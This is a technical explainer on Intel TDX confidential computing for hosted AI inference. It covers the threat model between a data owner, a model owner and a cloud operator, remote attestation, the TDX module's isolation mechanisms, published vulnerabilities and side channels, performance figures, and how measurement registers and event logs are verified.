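# Confidential computing with Intel TDX: remote attestation and reliance on the cloud operator for AI workloads

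## Data in use and the parties to a rented AI service

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a feature of Intel's server processors that protects virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. It runs a virtual machine in memory that the rest of the server's software cannot read. It also produces signed evidence of what started inside that virtual machine, which a remote user can check before sending anything confidential. TDX is one of several confidential computing technologies that processor makers developed for customers who want to rent computers without exposing their data to the computers' owner.

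Engineers commonly sort data into three states: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use in a computer's memory and processor while a program works on it. Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections, protects data in transit. Neither protects data in use, because ordinary processor instructions need unencrypted values, so the program must first decrypt the data into memory.

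Inference, which means running a trained model on new input, consists largely of multiplying the input by the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that this arithmetic needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove that need in principle. But Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), describe it as several orders of magnitude slower than normal execution and far from practical for any job that takes more than a few milliseconds unencrypted.

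The operator, the company that owns and runs the physical machines, is the party best placed to read data in use on a rented server. Its hypervisor creates the virtual machines and gives each one its share of physical memory. On an ordinary server the hypervisor can also read that memory. Intel describes the hypervisor and the host operating system as having full access to it, and Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, call the host's traditional access to a customer's data "unlimited". An administrator who controls the hypervisor can therefore copy a customer's memory while the customer's programs run. The copy may well contain the keys to the customer's encrypted disk and web connections, since software has to hold those keys in memory to use them. The customer's encryption does not prevent this copying, though contracts, access rules and audits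 may deter it.

### The clinic, the AI company and the operator

Suppose a clinic wants a language model to summarise patient notes. An AI company has a suitable model, whose weights it keeps secret, and runs it on a TDX server rented from a cloud operator. The server has a GPU, the processor that does most of the model's arithmetic. The clinic sends a note as a prompt and receives a summary. The prompts, the replies and the weights are all valuable, and they are now in the memory of a machine that belongs to neither the clinic nor the AI company.

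Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what each party wants. The clinic, as data owner, wants its prompts and replies hidden from both the AI company and the operator. The AI company, as model owner, wants the model's weights and architecture hidden from both the clinic and the operator. The operator, which has no secret of its own in the exchange, wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot access their data or model.

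Protecting prompts and protecting weights require separate engineering, and a service can do one without the other. If the clinic used a model whose weights anyone can download, only the notes would need protection.

Research papers often treat two of these parties as one. In both *SpliTEE* (2026) and *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a single provider owns the model and the server and serves a single user. The latter paper also assumes that the provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, on the grounds that detected tampering would destroy its business. Intel designed TDX to protect against a more hostile host, one that is malicious or that an attacker has taken over, as Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues explain in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Google's review of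 the technology.

The most important distinction for the clinic is between the operator, which TDX shuts out of the virtual machine, and the AI company, whose own software runs inside it. A confidential virtual machine hides its contents from the host and, as Thijsman and colleagues put it, assumes that everything inside is mutually trusted. Isolation therefore gives the clinic a great deal of protection against the operator, but by itself it gives none against the AI company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise conclude that unless the data owner can verify which software handles the data and where the data goes, it has to trust the model owner explicitly.

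The AI company's protection is also incomplete. A customer can send many prompts, collect the replies and try to deduce the model's parameters from them. *SpliTEE* leaves this kind of model stealing out of scope. Memory isolation does not prevent it, because the customer uses only the answers the service is meant to give.

### Confidential computing and the trusted computing base

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing on it in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The paper was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include the main suppliers of the technology. A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data inside it, or alter the code. According to the consortium,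 these parties may include the hypervisor, system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. "Attested" means that the environment can supply evidence about itself for an outsider to check.

Code secrecy is not one of the required properties. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that this is because the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from, so the host can read whatever the customer supplies at launch. The AI company therefore cannot keep its weights secret if it puts them unencrypted in the starting image. It has to start with software that contains no secrets, check that this software is running in a genuine TEE, and only then release the key to an encrypted copy of the weights.

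The consortium requires hardware-based protection because a breach in one layer of a computer can undo the security of every layer above it. A program cannot reliably defend itself against the operating system beneath it, nor can an operating system reliably defend itself against its hypervisor. When the processor enforces the protection, the customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor or its administrators.

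The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For an ordinary rented virtual machine, it includes the processor, the operator's boot firmware, host operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's own operating system and applications. Confidential computing aims to remove the operator's layers from the TCB. ANSSI divides what remains into a manufacturer's part (the processor and its firmware) and a user-provided part (the software inside the trusted execution environment, or TEE). The agency adds that the "user-provided" label overstates the user's role in current cloud products, since operators often supply the firmware that boots the protected virtual machine.

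A reduced TCB can still be large. Swidowski and colleagues found that version 1.5 of the TDX module, Intel's software for enforcing the isolation, added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0. The consortium's stated goal is only to stop the operator's access to data from being an "economically or logically viable" attack, and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

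### Checking a machine from a distance

The clinic never sees the server, so it would not notice if an operator sent the notes to an ordinary virtual machine that looks the same from outside. Remote attestation uses standard cryptography to let the clinic detect such a substitution.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that gives the same string. When a TEE records the hash of code or configuration as it loads, that hash is called a measurement.

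A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. To identify the key's owner, the person checking can use a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device or organisation. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on up a chain to a root key that the person checking has already decided to accept. For TDX, that root key belongs to Intel.

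The clinic can follow the certificate chain and check the signature to establish that a key Intel recognises signed a particular measurement. It still does not know what the measured software does. For that, it needs to know in advance which hash to expect and have some reason to trust the software that hash identifies.

The vocabulary for this process comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet and published RFC 9334 in January 2023. In that document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, assign the work to roles:

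- The attester produces evidence about itself. In the example this is the protected virtual machine, together with the hardware and firmware that measure it and sign the result.
- The verifier appraises the evidence. It compares the measurements with reference values, the ones it expects, and uses endorsements, statements in which a manufacturer vouches for its devices. Intel is the endorser here, and the AI company might publish the reference values.
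- The relying party acts on the verifier's result. The clinic does so when it decides whether to send a note.

The AI company is also a relying party when it decides whether to release the key to its weights. Birkholz and colleagues give examples of both situations. In one, a healthcare system refuses to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state. In the other, a manufacturer releases a machine learning model, or the key to it, only after attestation succeeds. The same server therefore has to satisfy two parties with different concerns.

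One organisation can fill several of these roles. The clinic could run its own verifier or pay for one. In what the RFC calls the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the clinic, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier beforehand and presents it to the clinic. Either way, the clinic has to trust whoever runs the verifier, so it would gain little from a verifier run by the operator it wants to check.

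Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice that someone makes about it. Attestation provides information about a system's trustworthiness, but the clinic still decides whether to trust it. Swidowski and colleagues say much the same of Google's customers, who may delegate the verification but "must ultimately own that decision".

### TDX beside SGX, SEV-SNP and Nitro

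Intel also makes an older technology related to TDX, and AMD and Amazon offer competing ones. These technologies differ in how much they isolate and in which company's engineering the customer relies on.

| Technology | What it isolates | Whom the customer must trust, besides the suppliers of the code inside |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application (an enclave) | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel |
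| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD |
| AWS Nitro System | Virtual machines on AWS, from AWS staff | AWS, which is also the operator |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate environment within a customer's rented machine, also from the customer's own users and software | AWS, which is also the operator |

SGX has the smallest protected unit, which makes the code inside easier to review, but developers must split each application into a trusted and an untrusted part. ANSSI observes that many avoid this by using frameworks that run entire applications inside an enclave, which loses the advantage of a small TCB. SGX also works poorly for programs that need a lot of memory, and it lacks support for GPUs. The AI company in the example needs both GPUs and a lot of memory, so a protected virtual machine suits it much better. TDX still uses an SGX enclave, though, to sign the evidence it sends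 to remote parties.

TDX and SEV-SNP are very similar from the customer's side. Intel's trust boundary for a trust domain excludes the platform administrator, the hypervisor and the BIOS. It includes the processor, the TDX module, some Intel-signed loading code and the signing enclave. AMD draws a similar boundary around its own hardware and firmware, including a separate security processor on the chip. AMD developed this design in stages. SEV kept memory confidential, SEV-ES extended confidentiality to processor registers, and SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that tampers with memory. With both products, the clinic shifts its reliance from the operator to a chip maker that does not run the data centre.

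AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that its Nitro servers give no person or system a way to log in to the host or read a customer's memory, and that staff can do maintenance only through a restricted set of logged commands. AWS designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor and operates the servers, so the customer relies on the operator's account of its own restraint. Wilson (2026), an AWS engineer, lists among the themes of the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". In support of AWS's account, Wilson cites restrictions in the service terms, a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, and a new isolation component whose correctness rests on 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. This is serious evidence about the design, but a customer who fears AWS itself, or a government able to compel it, still has no independent manufacturer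 to vouch for the system.

### What confidential computing does not promise

None of these technologies guarantees that a service keeps running. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory, and the operator can make it stop at any time. The Confidential Computing Consortium places denial of service out of scope for this reason, as do the Linux and Google documents. If the operator switches off the server, the clinic loses its summaries, and TDX is not designed to prevent that.

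The consortium's definition puts basic physical attacks in scope, such as monitoring the connection between processor and memory, but according to ANSSI, the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. When researchers reported an attack on SEV-SNP that needed access to the motherboard, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside its published threat model. Software developers also remain partly responsible for defending against side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from timing, power use or patterns of memory access.

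The trusted parts can also have flaws. Swidowski and colleagues found one in the TDX module that let a hypervisor fully compromise a trust domain, and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel has since fixed all five. The researchers still conclude that TDX lets customers build effective layers of protection, "especially against insider risk". ANSSI judges confidential computing not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and tells users worried about such attacks to find a provider they trust or to use dedicated hardware in a controlled place. Google sells TDX machines and so has an interest in the more favorable verdict. The two positions are still fairly close, since ANSSI also recommends turning the protection on as an additional layer because it makes reading a customer's memory harder, even for someone with administrator privileges.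 For the clinic, TDX offers stronger protection against a curious employee of the operator than against an operator determined to get the notes.

Finally, isolating a program does not change what the program does. ANSSI cites weak passwords and SQL injection, a common way of making a database run an attacker's commands, as faults that a confidential virtual machine does not correct. TDX also will not stop the AI company's server from writing every patient note to a log and sending the log to the company's own office, if the company designed it to do so.

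## How TDX isolates a virtual machine from the operator

An ordinary hypervisor allocates the server's processors, memory and devices among the virtual machines and prevents each virtual machine from accessing the others' data. TDX leaves allocation to the operator's hypervisor and assigns isolation to the TDX module, Intel-signed software that the hypervisor can call but cannot read or alter. Intel calls a virtual machine protected by the module a trust domain.

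### The TDX module and its processor mode

A processor's mode determines which instructions a program may use and which memory it may reach. Intel's older virtualisation features provide a privileged mode for the hypervisor and a restricted one for virtual machines. TDX adds a second pair of modes, which Intel calls Secure-Arbitration Mode (SEAM). The TDX module runs in the privileged half of SEAM and trust domains run in the restricted half, according to *Intel TDX Demystified*, an analysis by IBM researchers (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2024).

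To start or resume a trust domain, the hypervisor must call the module with the SEAMCALL instruction, which switches the processor into SEAM and starts the module at a fixed point in its code. The module checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the hypervisor. A trust domain makes its own requests to the module with a different instruction, TDCALL. A hostile hypervisor can send requests in any order and with any inputs, so the module has to handle every combination safely.

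The module also takes control whenever a trust domain stops running. When an ordinary virtual machine pauses, the hypervisor can read the processor's registers, which may hold part of a patient note or an encryption key. With TDX, the module saves the registers in encrypted memory and clears or isolates what remains in the processor before the hypervisor resumes. When the trust domain needs the hypervisor's help, for instance to emulate a hardware device, its operating system selects the few values the hypervisor needs, and the module passes on only those. The operating system has to be modified to do this, but the applications don't.

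### Loading and verifying the module

The operator's own software starts loading the TDX module, so Intel uses a chain of checks to verify that the module is genuine. During boot, the firmware reserves a region of memory for SEAM. The processor then authenticates a small Intel-signed loader and runs it in the processor's internal memory. That loader verifies a second loader and places it in the reserved region, where it stays to install the TDX module and any later updates.

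The second loader checks Intel's signature on the module, computes the module's hash and compares its security version number with that of any module already present. It records the hash and the version number, which later appear in attestation reports. Since version 1.5, the operator can replace the module without shutting down the trust domains, which pause while the loader installs the new version.

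Intel publishes the source code of the module and both loaders. Cheng and colleagues point out that customers who read it must still trust Intel to have built the signed version from the same code. The module and both loaders also depend on MCHECK, closed-source Intel firmware that checks whether the platform is set up correctly, including the boundaries of the reserved region. Swidowski and colleagues describe MCHECK as undocumented and complex.

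### Encryption keys and the owner bit

The processor encrypts a trust domain's data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, in blocks of 64 bytes.

Each trust domain has its own encryption key. When the hypervisor creates a domain, it picks an unused key number, and the module has the processor generate a new key for that number. The key stays inside the processor's encryption engine, and all software, including the module, refers to it only by number. The number occupies the upper bits of each memory address, and the engine uses it to select the key. Only software running in SEAM may use the numbers set aside for trust domains.

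Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from corrupting a trust domain's memory. TDX therefore attaches an owner bit to each 64-byte block of memory, and the processor sets this bit when it writes the block with a trust domain's key. If software outside SEAM reads a block with this bit set, it receives only zeros. If it writes to the block, the processor clears the bit, and the domain's next read of the block raises an error instead of returning altered data.

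TDX also has a stronger mode that stores a cryptographic checksum with each block. The checksum detects changes that bypass the normal route to memory, such as bits that an attacker flips by disturbing neighbouring memory cells. Neither mode detects when an attacker with physical access restores an old block with its old checksum and owner bit.

### Private memory, shared memory and address translation

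A trust domain has to communicate with the outside world, so it divides its memory into a private part and a shared part. The keys and owner bits described above protect the private part. The shared part is ordinary memory that the hypervisor and the server's devices can read and write.

Suppose the clinic sends a note over an encrypted web connection. The network card cannot write to private memory, so the encrypted note arrives in shared memory. The trust domain copies it into private memory and decrypts it there with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. The reply takes the same route in reverse. TDX itself does not protect shared memory, so if the AI company's software placed an unencrypted note there by mistake, the operator could read it.

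The domain must also treat everything it receives through shared memory as possibly hostile. Linux limits this risk by allowing only a few hardened device drivers inside a trust domain.

Address translation also needs protection. Addresses used by a program in a virtual machine pass through two tables. The guest operating system controls the first, which maps each address to a location in the memory that the virtual machine appears to have. The second maps that location to physical memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls the second table. If it did so for a domain, a hostile hypervisor could swap two pages of the domain's memory without decrypting either, and the program would use the wrong data without detecting the swap.

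The TDX module controls the second-level page table for private memory, which is encrypted with the trust domain's key. The module also records which domain owns each physical page. The hypervisor still proposes which pages to use, but the trust domain must accept a page before it is added to the domain's main memory. The hypervisor controls a separate table for shared memory.

### The life of a trust domain

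The hypervisor assembles the trust domain, although it cannot look inside the finished result. The sequence is as follows:

1. The hypervisor asks the module to create a domain and supplies a memory page and an unused key number. The module has the processor generate the key.
2. The hypervisor supplies more pages for the module's records about the domain. It also supplies the domain's settings, including its security attributes.
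3. The hypervisor adds virtual processors and the first pages of memory content. The module copies this content into private memory and adds it to the domain's measurement.
4. The hypervisor asks the module to finalise the measurement. The initial measurement (MRTD) can no longer change, and the domain can run.
5. The domain starts its operating system and applications. The AI company can now check the attestation evidence and release the key to its weights.
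6. To shut the domain down, the hypervisor asks the module to block it, and then reclaims its memory and key number.

The operator could substitute other starting content in step 3, but this would change the measurement, so a customer who checks it would notice.

One of the attributes in step 2 is debug, which lets developers examine a malfunctioning domain by giving the hypervisor complete access to its private memory and processor state. A domain with debug switched on uses the same hardware and module as any other, but the operator can read all the data in it. Attestation evidence includes the attributes, so the clinic should check them and refuse to send notes to any domain that has debug switched on.

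### What the hypervisor still controls

The hypervisor keeps a great deal of control over a trust domain's resources, as the table shows.

| Resource | What the hypervisor controls | What TDX prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | When each virtual processor runs and when to interrupt it | Reading or changing the registers of a paused domain |
| Private memory | Which physical pages it offers to the domain | Reading the contents, or changing them unnoticed |
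| Shared memory | All of its contents | Nothing, so the domain must encrypt what it puts there |
| Devices and network | Which devices the domain can use and whether data arrives | Direct access by devices to private memory |
| Starting and stopping | When the domain starts, pauses and ends | Starting different initial content under the same measurement |

Cheng and colleagues add that the hypervisor can manipulate the time the domain reads, its sources of random numbers and the tables that describe its hardware. Software inside the domain has to guard against false values.

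### Live migration and partitioning

Cloud operators regularly move running virtual machines between servers, for instance to replace hardware or balance load. Version 1.0 of the TDX module did not support this, but version 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another server with only a short pause.

The hypervisor cannot copy a trust domain's memory to another server, so each server runs a small helper called a migration trust domain. The two helpers check each other's attestation evidence and exchange encryption keys. The TDX module on the first server uses these keys to encrypt the domain's memory, registers and settings. The hypervisors then transfer the encrypted data, and the module on the second server rebuilds the domain. The helper becomes part of the trusted computing base because a malicious helper could give the keys to the operator.

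Version 1.5 also introduced partitioning, in which one main virtual machine inside a trust domain manages up to three others. This lets customers run an older operating system that doesn't support TDX (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*). Intel says that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses partitioning in its TDX machines. The main virtual machine does some of a hypervisor's work inside the trust domain, so a customer has to know who supplied that machine's software.

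### Security reviews of the module

The module, instead of the hypervisor, protects every trust domain, so a mistake in it can expose all of them. Google and Microsoft, which both rent out TDX machines, have examined it with Intel.

In 2023, Google Cloud and Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, reported on the pre-release source code of version 1.0 of the TDX module. They confirmed 10 vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before the final products came out, and identified five other areas to strengthen. The module has changed so much since then that the review is now mainly of historical interest.

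Hania and colleagues spent four months reviewing version 1.5 of the TDX module. The Microsoft team built an emulator that runs the module without TDX hardware, and the joint team examined 29 possible lines of attack. They found six vulnerabilities and made 15 recommendations for further hardening. Three of the six broke the central guarantee of TDX by letting an attacker either forge a domain's attestation data or take over the module completely.

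Four of the six flaws were in live migration. One resulted from circular reasoning in the design. A customer could trust the migration helper only if the attestation data was genuine, but during a migration, only the helper protected that data. An operator with a malicious helper could therefore send its own domain through a migration, alter the recorded measurements on the way, and end up with a malicious domain that appeared to be the AI company's, with a genuine processor signature on the evidence. Intel fixed this by making the helper's hash impossible to change in transit, so the evidence would reveal the malicious helper.

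Google reviewed TDX again in 2025, examining version 1.5, and published its findings with Intel in February 2026. The five-month review focused on migration and partitioning. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, reports that the Google team found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. The team read the code by hand, wrote its own testing tools and used Google's AI models to look for flaws.

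Neither the Microsoft review nor Google's later one covered MCHECK or the SGX enclave that signs attestation evidence. Swidowski and colleagues also left out the migration helper, which was not yet ready for review. All of these reviews found serious flaws in code that Intel's engineers had already checked. The latest review may also have missed some, so customers have good reason to want more.

### A flaw that took effect after attestation

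The most serious of Google's five findings was CVE-2025-30513, which let a hostile host make a migratable trust domain debuggable and so gain full access to its contents. Intel (2026) rated its severity 8.4 out of 10.

When a domain arrives on a new server, the module checks its attributes and refuses any migratable domain that has debug switched on. But the module could pause during an import and, while paused, still accept a request intended for building a new domain. A hypervisor could use that request to change the attributes after the module had checked them. The module then resumed the import without checking them again.

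Suppose the AI company checked the evidence, confirmed that debug was off and released the key to its weights, and the clinic began sending notes. The operator could still start a migration, even one from the server to itself, and use the flaw to read the domain's memory. The evidence was accurate when the processor signed it, but attestation describes a trust domain only at one moment. The customer relies on the module to preserve the important properties afterwards, and the flaw let the operator remove one of them after the customer had checked the evidence.

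The operator could leave the migration unfinished, keep the original domain running, and read its memory as the clinic sent more notes. It could also extract passwords or disk encryption keys and use them later.

The attack worked only on domains that allowed migration, and a domain's attestation evidence shows whether it does. Swidowski and colleagues therefore advised customers to check that migration was off until Intel's fix had reached every server. The fix adds a state to the import process that blocks the conflicting request. Google found no sign that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its customers.

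On 11 August 2026, bulletin GCP-2026-053 in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported several high-severity vulnerabilities that affected all of its TDX machines. They could let someone who controlled the host bypass attestation checks, reach restricted registers or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers and told customers to act only if they had received a separate notice.

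The bulletin refers to six Intel advisories. One describes three flaws in the TDX module, the worst of which could expose and alter confidential data (Intel, 2026). Another describes a less serious flaw in Xeon 6 processors (Intel, 2026). Intel employees found all four flaws. Two more of the six advisories concern the module and the processor's microcode, according to *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), a notice from Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research organisation that runs its own TDX systems.

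The three TDX module flaws that Intel announced in August affected version 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors. Intel had fixed Google's February findings in versions 1.5.24 and 1.5.25, but a server running either version still had the August flaws. Customers therefore have to keep checking the module version in a server's attestation evidence.

### Timing and cache side channels

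The hypervisor cannot read a domain's memory, but it can still use side channels against the domain, because the domain shares processor caches with other software on the server and the hypervisor controls when the domain is interrupted.

The hypervisor can observe the domain far more precisely by single-stepping it, which means interrupting it after every instruction and looking for traces of what that instruction did. Intel built a countermeasure into TDX that detects suspiciously frequent interruptions and then tries to hide the domain's progress.

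*TDXdown* defeated both parts of the TDX module's countermeasure against single-stepping. It reliably single-stepped trust domains by making the module mismeasure how much time had passed. It also showed that the countermeasure itself leaked the number of instructions a domain had executed. These counts reveal much less than single-stepping does, but they were enough for a complete attack in the paper on the cryptographic library wolfSSL.

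Intel strengthened the countermeasure in version 1.5.06 of the module, which stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time. *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*, a conference talk on the fix, notes that researchers inside and outside Intel had separately found two different ways around the original countermeasure.

Even after the improvement, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) found new ways to single-step a trust domain. In *TDXploit*, they also presented a cache attack that can target any location in the domain's memory. They recovered a complete encryption key from an AES implementation after observing 8,986 encryptions. Combining the two techniques, they also recovered the secret behind a one-time password from a single observation. They concluded that TDX needs further protections.

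These attacks exploit programs whose timing or memory access depends on a secret. Careful programmers can avoid this dependence in cryptographic code, which is short and handles secrets in predictable ways. A language model server is a much larger program, and its developers usually want it to skip unnecessary work.

*SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack that recovers tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, from servers that save computation by running only some parts of the model at each step. The hypervisor can observe which memory pages a domain uses, when it requests more memory and which parts of a disk it reads. If the choice of model parts depends on the text, these patterns can reveal the text. The clinic's notes could leak this way without the operator decrypting the domain's memory.

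Swidowski and colleagues excluded leaks through memory access patterns from their review. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) observe that most confidential computing services also leave processor side channels out of their threat models. This leaves the problem to application developers, who lack practical tools for measuring what their programs leak. The clinic should therefore ask the AI company whether the text of a prompt affects how its serving software accesses memory.

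### The cost in speed

Encryption and the extra switches into the module slow a trust domain down, but the loss is small for most processor work in current measurements. Microsoft's *Closing the Azure Confidential VM Performance Gap with Intel® TDX*, published in November 2026, reports tests that Intel ran on Azure. Intel compared TDX machines with ordinary virtual machines on the same fifth-generation Xeon processors. Each machine had 16 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory, and Intel ran each test three times.

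| Test | Speed of the TDX machine, as a share of an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2017, a set of processor benchmarks | 97–99% |
| WordPress website on the NGINX web server | 97% |
| PostgreSQL database | 86% |

Intel sells the processors and Microsoft rents out the machines, so both benefit from reporting a small number. The comparison is still fair, because it uses the same generation of processor on both sides and the companies published the unflattering database result with the others.

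The database may have lost more because it moves more data in and out of the domain. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* explains that copying data through an intermediate buffer adds delay and uses processor time. Intel has not yet shown that this causes the gap, and plans to repeat the database test once a faster network connection is available for these machines. The clinic's prompts and summaries are short text, so copying them should add little overhead. None of these tests used a GPU, though, and the AI company's model runs mostly on one.

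## What the measurements record and what they leave out

The operator's hypervisor assembles every trust domain, so the clinic and the AI company need a record of its contents that the operator cannot falsify. The TDX module and the software inside the domain create this record as the domain starts. It consists of hashes and a few settings, which the server later turns into a signed quote.

### The measured fields

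Intel's specification of the TDX module lists the fields that a remote party can check. The main ones are:

| Field | What it holds | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Hash of the domain's initial contents | The TDX module, while the hypervisor builds the domain |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Hashes of what the domain loads later | Software inside the domain, at any time |
| MRCONFIGID | An identifier for settings the owner did not define, such as those of the operating system | The hypervisor, at creation |
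| MROWNER | An identifier for the domain's owner | The hypervisor, at creation |
| MROWNERCONFIG | An identifier for the owner's own settings, such as those of the application | The hypervisor, at creation |
| Attributes and XFAM | Security settings, such as debug, and the optional processor features the domain may use | The hypervisor, at creation |
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module | The loader that installs the module |
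| SERVTD_HASH | Hash of any helper domains, such as the migration helper | The TDX module, at the end of the build and after a migration |

MRTD is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. Whenever the hypervisor adds a page of memory, the module feeds the page's address into the hash. A separate command feeds in the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. The hypervisor may skip that command, for example when the domain's firmware will erase the page before using it. Skipping it changes MRTD, but the result doesn't depend on what the page held, so the verifier has to rely on the firmware to erase it.

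TDX does not interpret the three configuration and owner fields. The operator can put any value in them when it creates the domain, including another customer's identifier, but cannot change them afterwards. They become useful when software inside the domain checks them. For example, the AI company could ask the operator to put the hash of its settings file in MROWNERCONFIG, and could write its software to reject any file with a different hash.

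*EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces sample results from Intel's and Microsoft's verification services. All three of these fields are zero in both samples. The four RTMRs are also zero, which means the software in those domains recorded nothing after the initial contents. A verifier could identify the firmware from such a result, but not the operating system or the application.

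An operator can update the TDX module while a domain is running. After an update, MRSEAM and the main version field still describe the module present when the domain was created, while a second version field, TEE_TCB_SVN2, gives the current module's version. A customer checking whether a server has the August 2026 fixes should therefore look at TEE_TCB_SVN2.

### The extend rule

MRTD is final before the domain runs, but most of the domain's software loads later. In principle, the hypervisor could include all of that software in the initial contents. However, *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg) cites a study of AMD's SEV in which measuring and encrypting even moderately sized initial contents made startup prohibitively slow. Confidential virtual machines therefore start with a small firmware image, and each stage measures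 the next.

The RTMRs hold these later measurements. Each one starts as 48 zero bytes, and software inside the domain can change it only by extending it:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new digest)

The symbol ‖ means the two strings are joined end to end, and the new digest is usually the hash of the item about to load. Linux applies the same rule, so a program that writes 48 bytes to an RTMR's file extends the register rather than overwriting it (Linux kernel documentation, 2025).

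Under this rule, the final value depends on the order of recording, because each result becomes part of the next input. If H is SHA-384 and 0 is the 48 zero bytes, recording *a* and then *b* gives H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). Recording *b* first gives H(H(0 ‖ *b*) ‖ *a*), which is different unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash.

Undoing an extension is computationally infeasible, because an attacker would have to find a digest *x* for which H(current value ‖ *x*) equals the earlier value. The registers return to zero only when the hypervisor builds a new domain.

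This makes it hard for software to avoid being recorded, provided that each stage measures the next before starting it. A malicious kernel could record false digests for everything it loads, but the software that loaded the kernel has already recorded the kernel's own digest, and the kernel can't remove it.

### One boot chain and its event log

According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, MRTD records the firmware, RTMR0 records the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 records the boot loader, and RTMR2 records the kernel and its command line. RTMR3 is for the customer. Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib header file* (2025) likewise defines firmware measurements only for MRTD and RTMR0 through RTMR2.

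Suppose the AI company's domain follows this layout. In the simplified chain below, each lower-case letter stands for the digest of one item.

| Item | Register | Value after recording the item |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | *F* |
| Firmware configuration | RTMR0 | H(0 ‖ *s*) |
| Boot loader | RTMR1 | H(0 ‖ *b*) |
| Kernel | RTMR2 | *A* = H(0 ‖ *k*) |
| Kernel command line | RTMR2 | *B* = H(*A* ‖ *c*) |
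| Initial disk | RTMR2 | *C* = H(*B* ‖ *d*) |
| Container image with the model server | RTMR3 | H(0 ‖ *m*) |

The command line is a string of options the kernel reads at startup. The initial disk is a small temporary file system with the programs that find and open the main file system. Google's list does not mention the initial disk, so its place in RTMR2 is an assumption, and a customer should check where the boot software records it. The container image packages the model server with the libraries it needs. The AI company has to write the code that hashes this image and extends RTMR3. Without that code, RTMR3 stays at zero and the evidence does not identify the model server.

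The final value *C* does not reveal which items went into it. Xing (2024), an Intel engineer proposing a *Unified Measurement Register ABI for TVMs* for Linux, called such values "not fully informative on their own". The boot software therefore also keeps an event log, which lists each digest in order with its register and a description. The verifier replays the log:

1. It starts with 48 zero bytes.
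2. It applies the extend rule to the logged digests *k*, *c* and *d* in turn, which gives *A*, *B* and *C*.
3. It compares *C* with the RTMR2 value in the signed evidence.
4. If the two match, it compares *k*, *c* and *d* with their reference values.

The log needs no separate signature, because if the operator changed, removed or reordered a digest, the replay would end in a different value. The descriptions lack this protection, because only the digests enter the register. A verifier that reads the command line from the log should therefore hash that text and check that the result is *c*.

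Suppose the operator adds a boot option that opens an administrator's shell before the model server starts. This changes the command line's digest to *c′*, so RTMR2 goes from *A* to *B′* = H(*A* ‖ *c′*) and ends at *C′* = H(*B′* ‖ *d*). The final value is different even though the kernel and the initial disk are the same. If the operator supplies the old log, the replay ends at *C* and does not match the register. If it supplies the true log, the replay matches, but the log contains *c′*, which has no reference value. The verifier should reject the domain in both cases.

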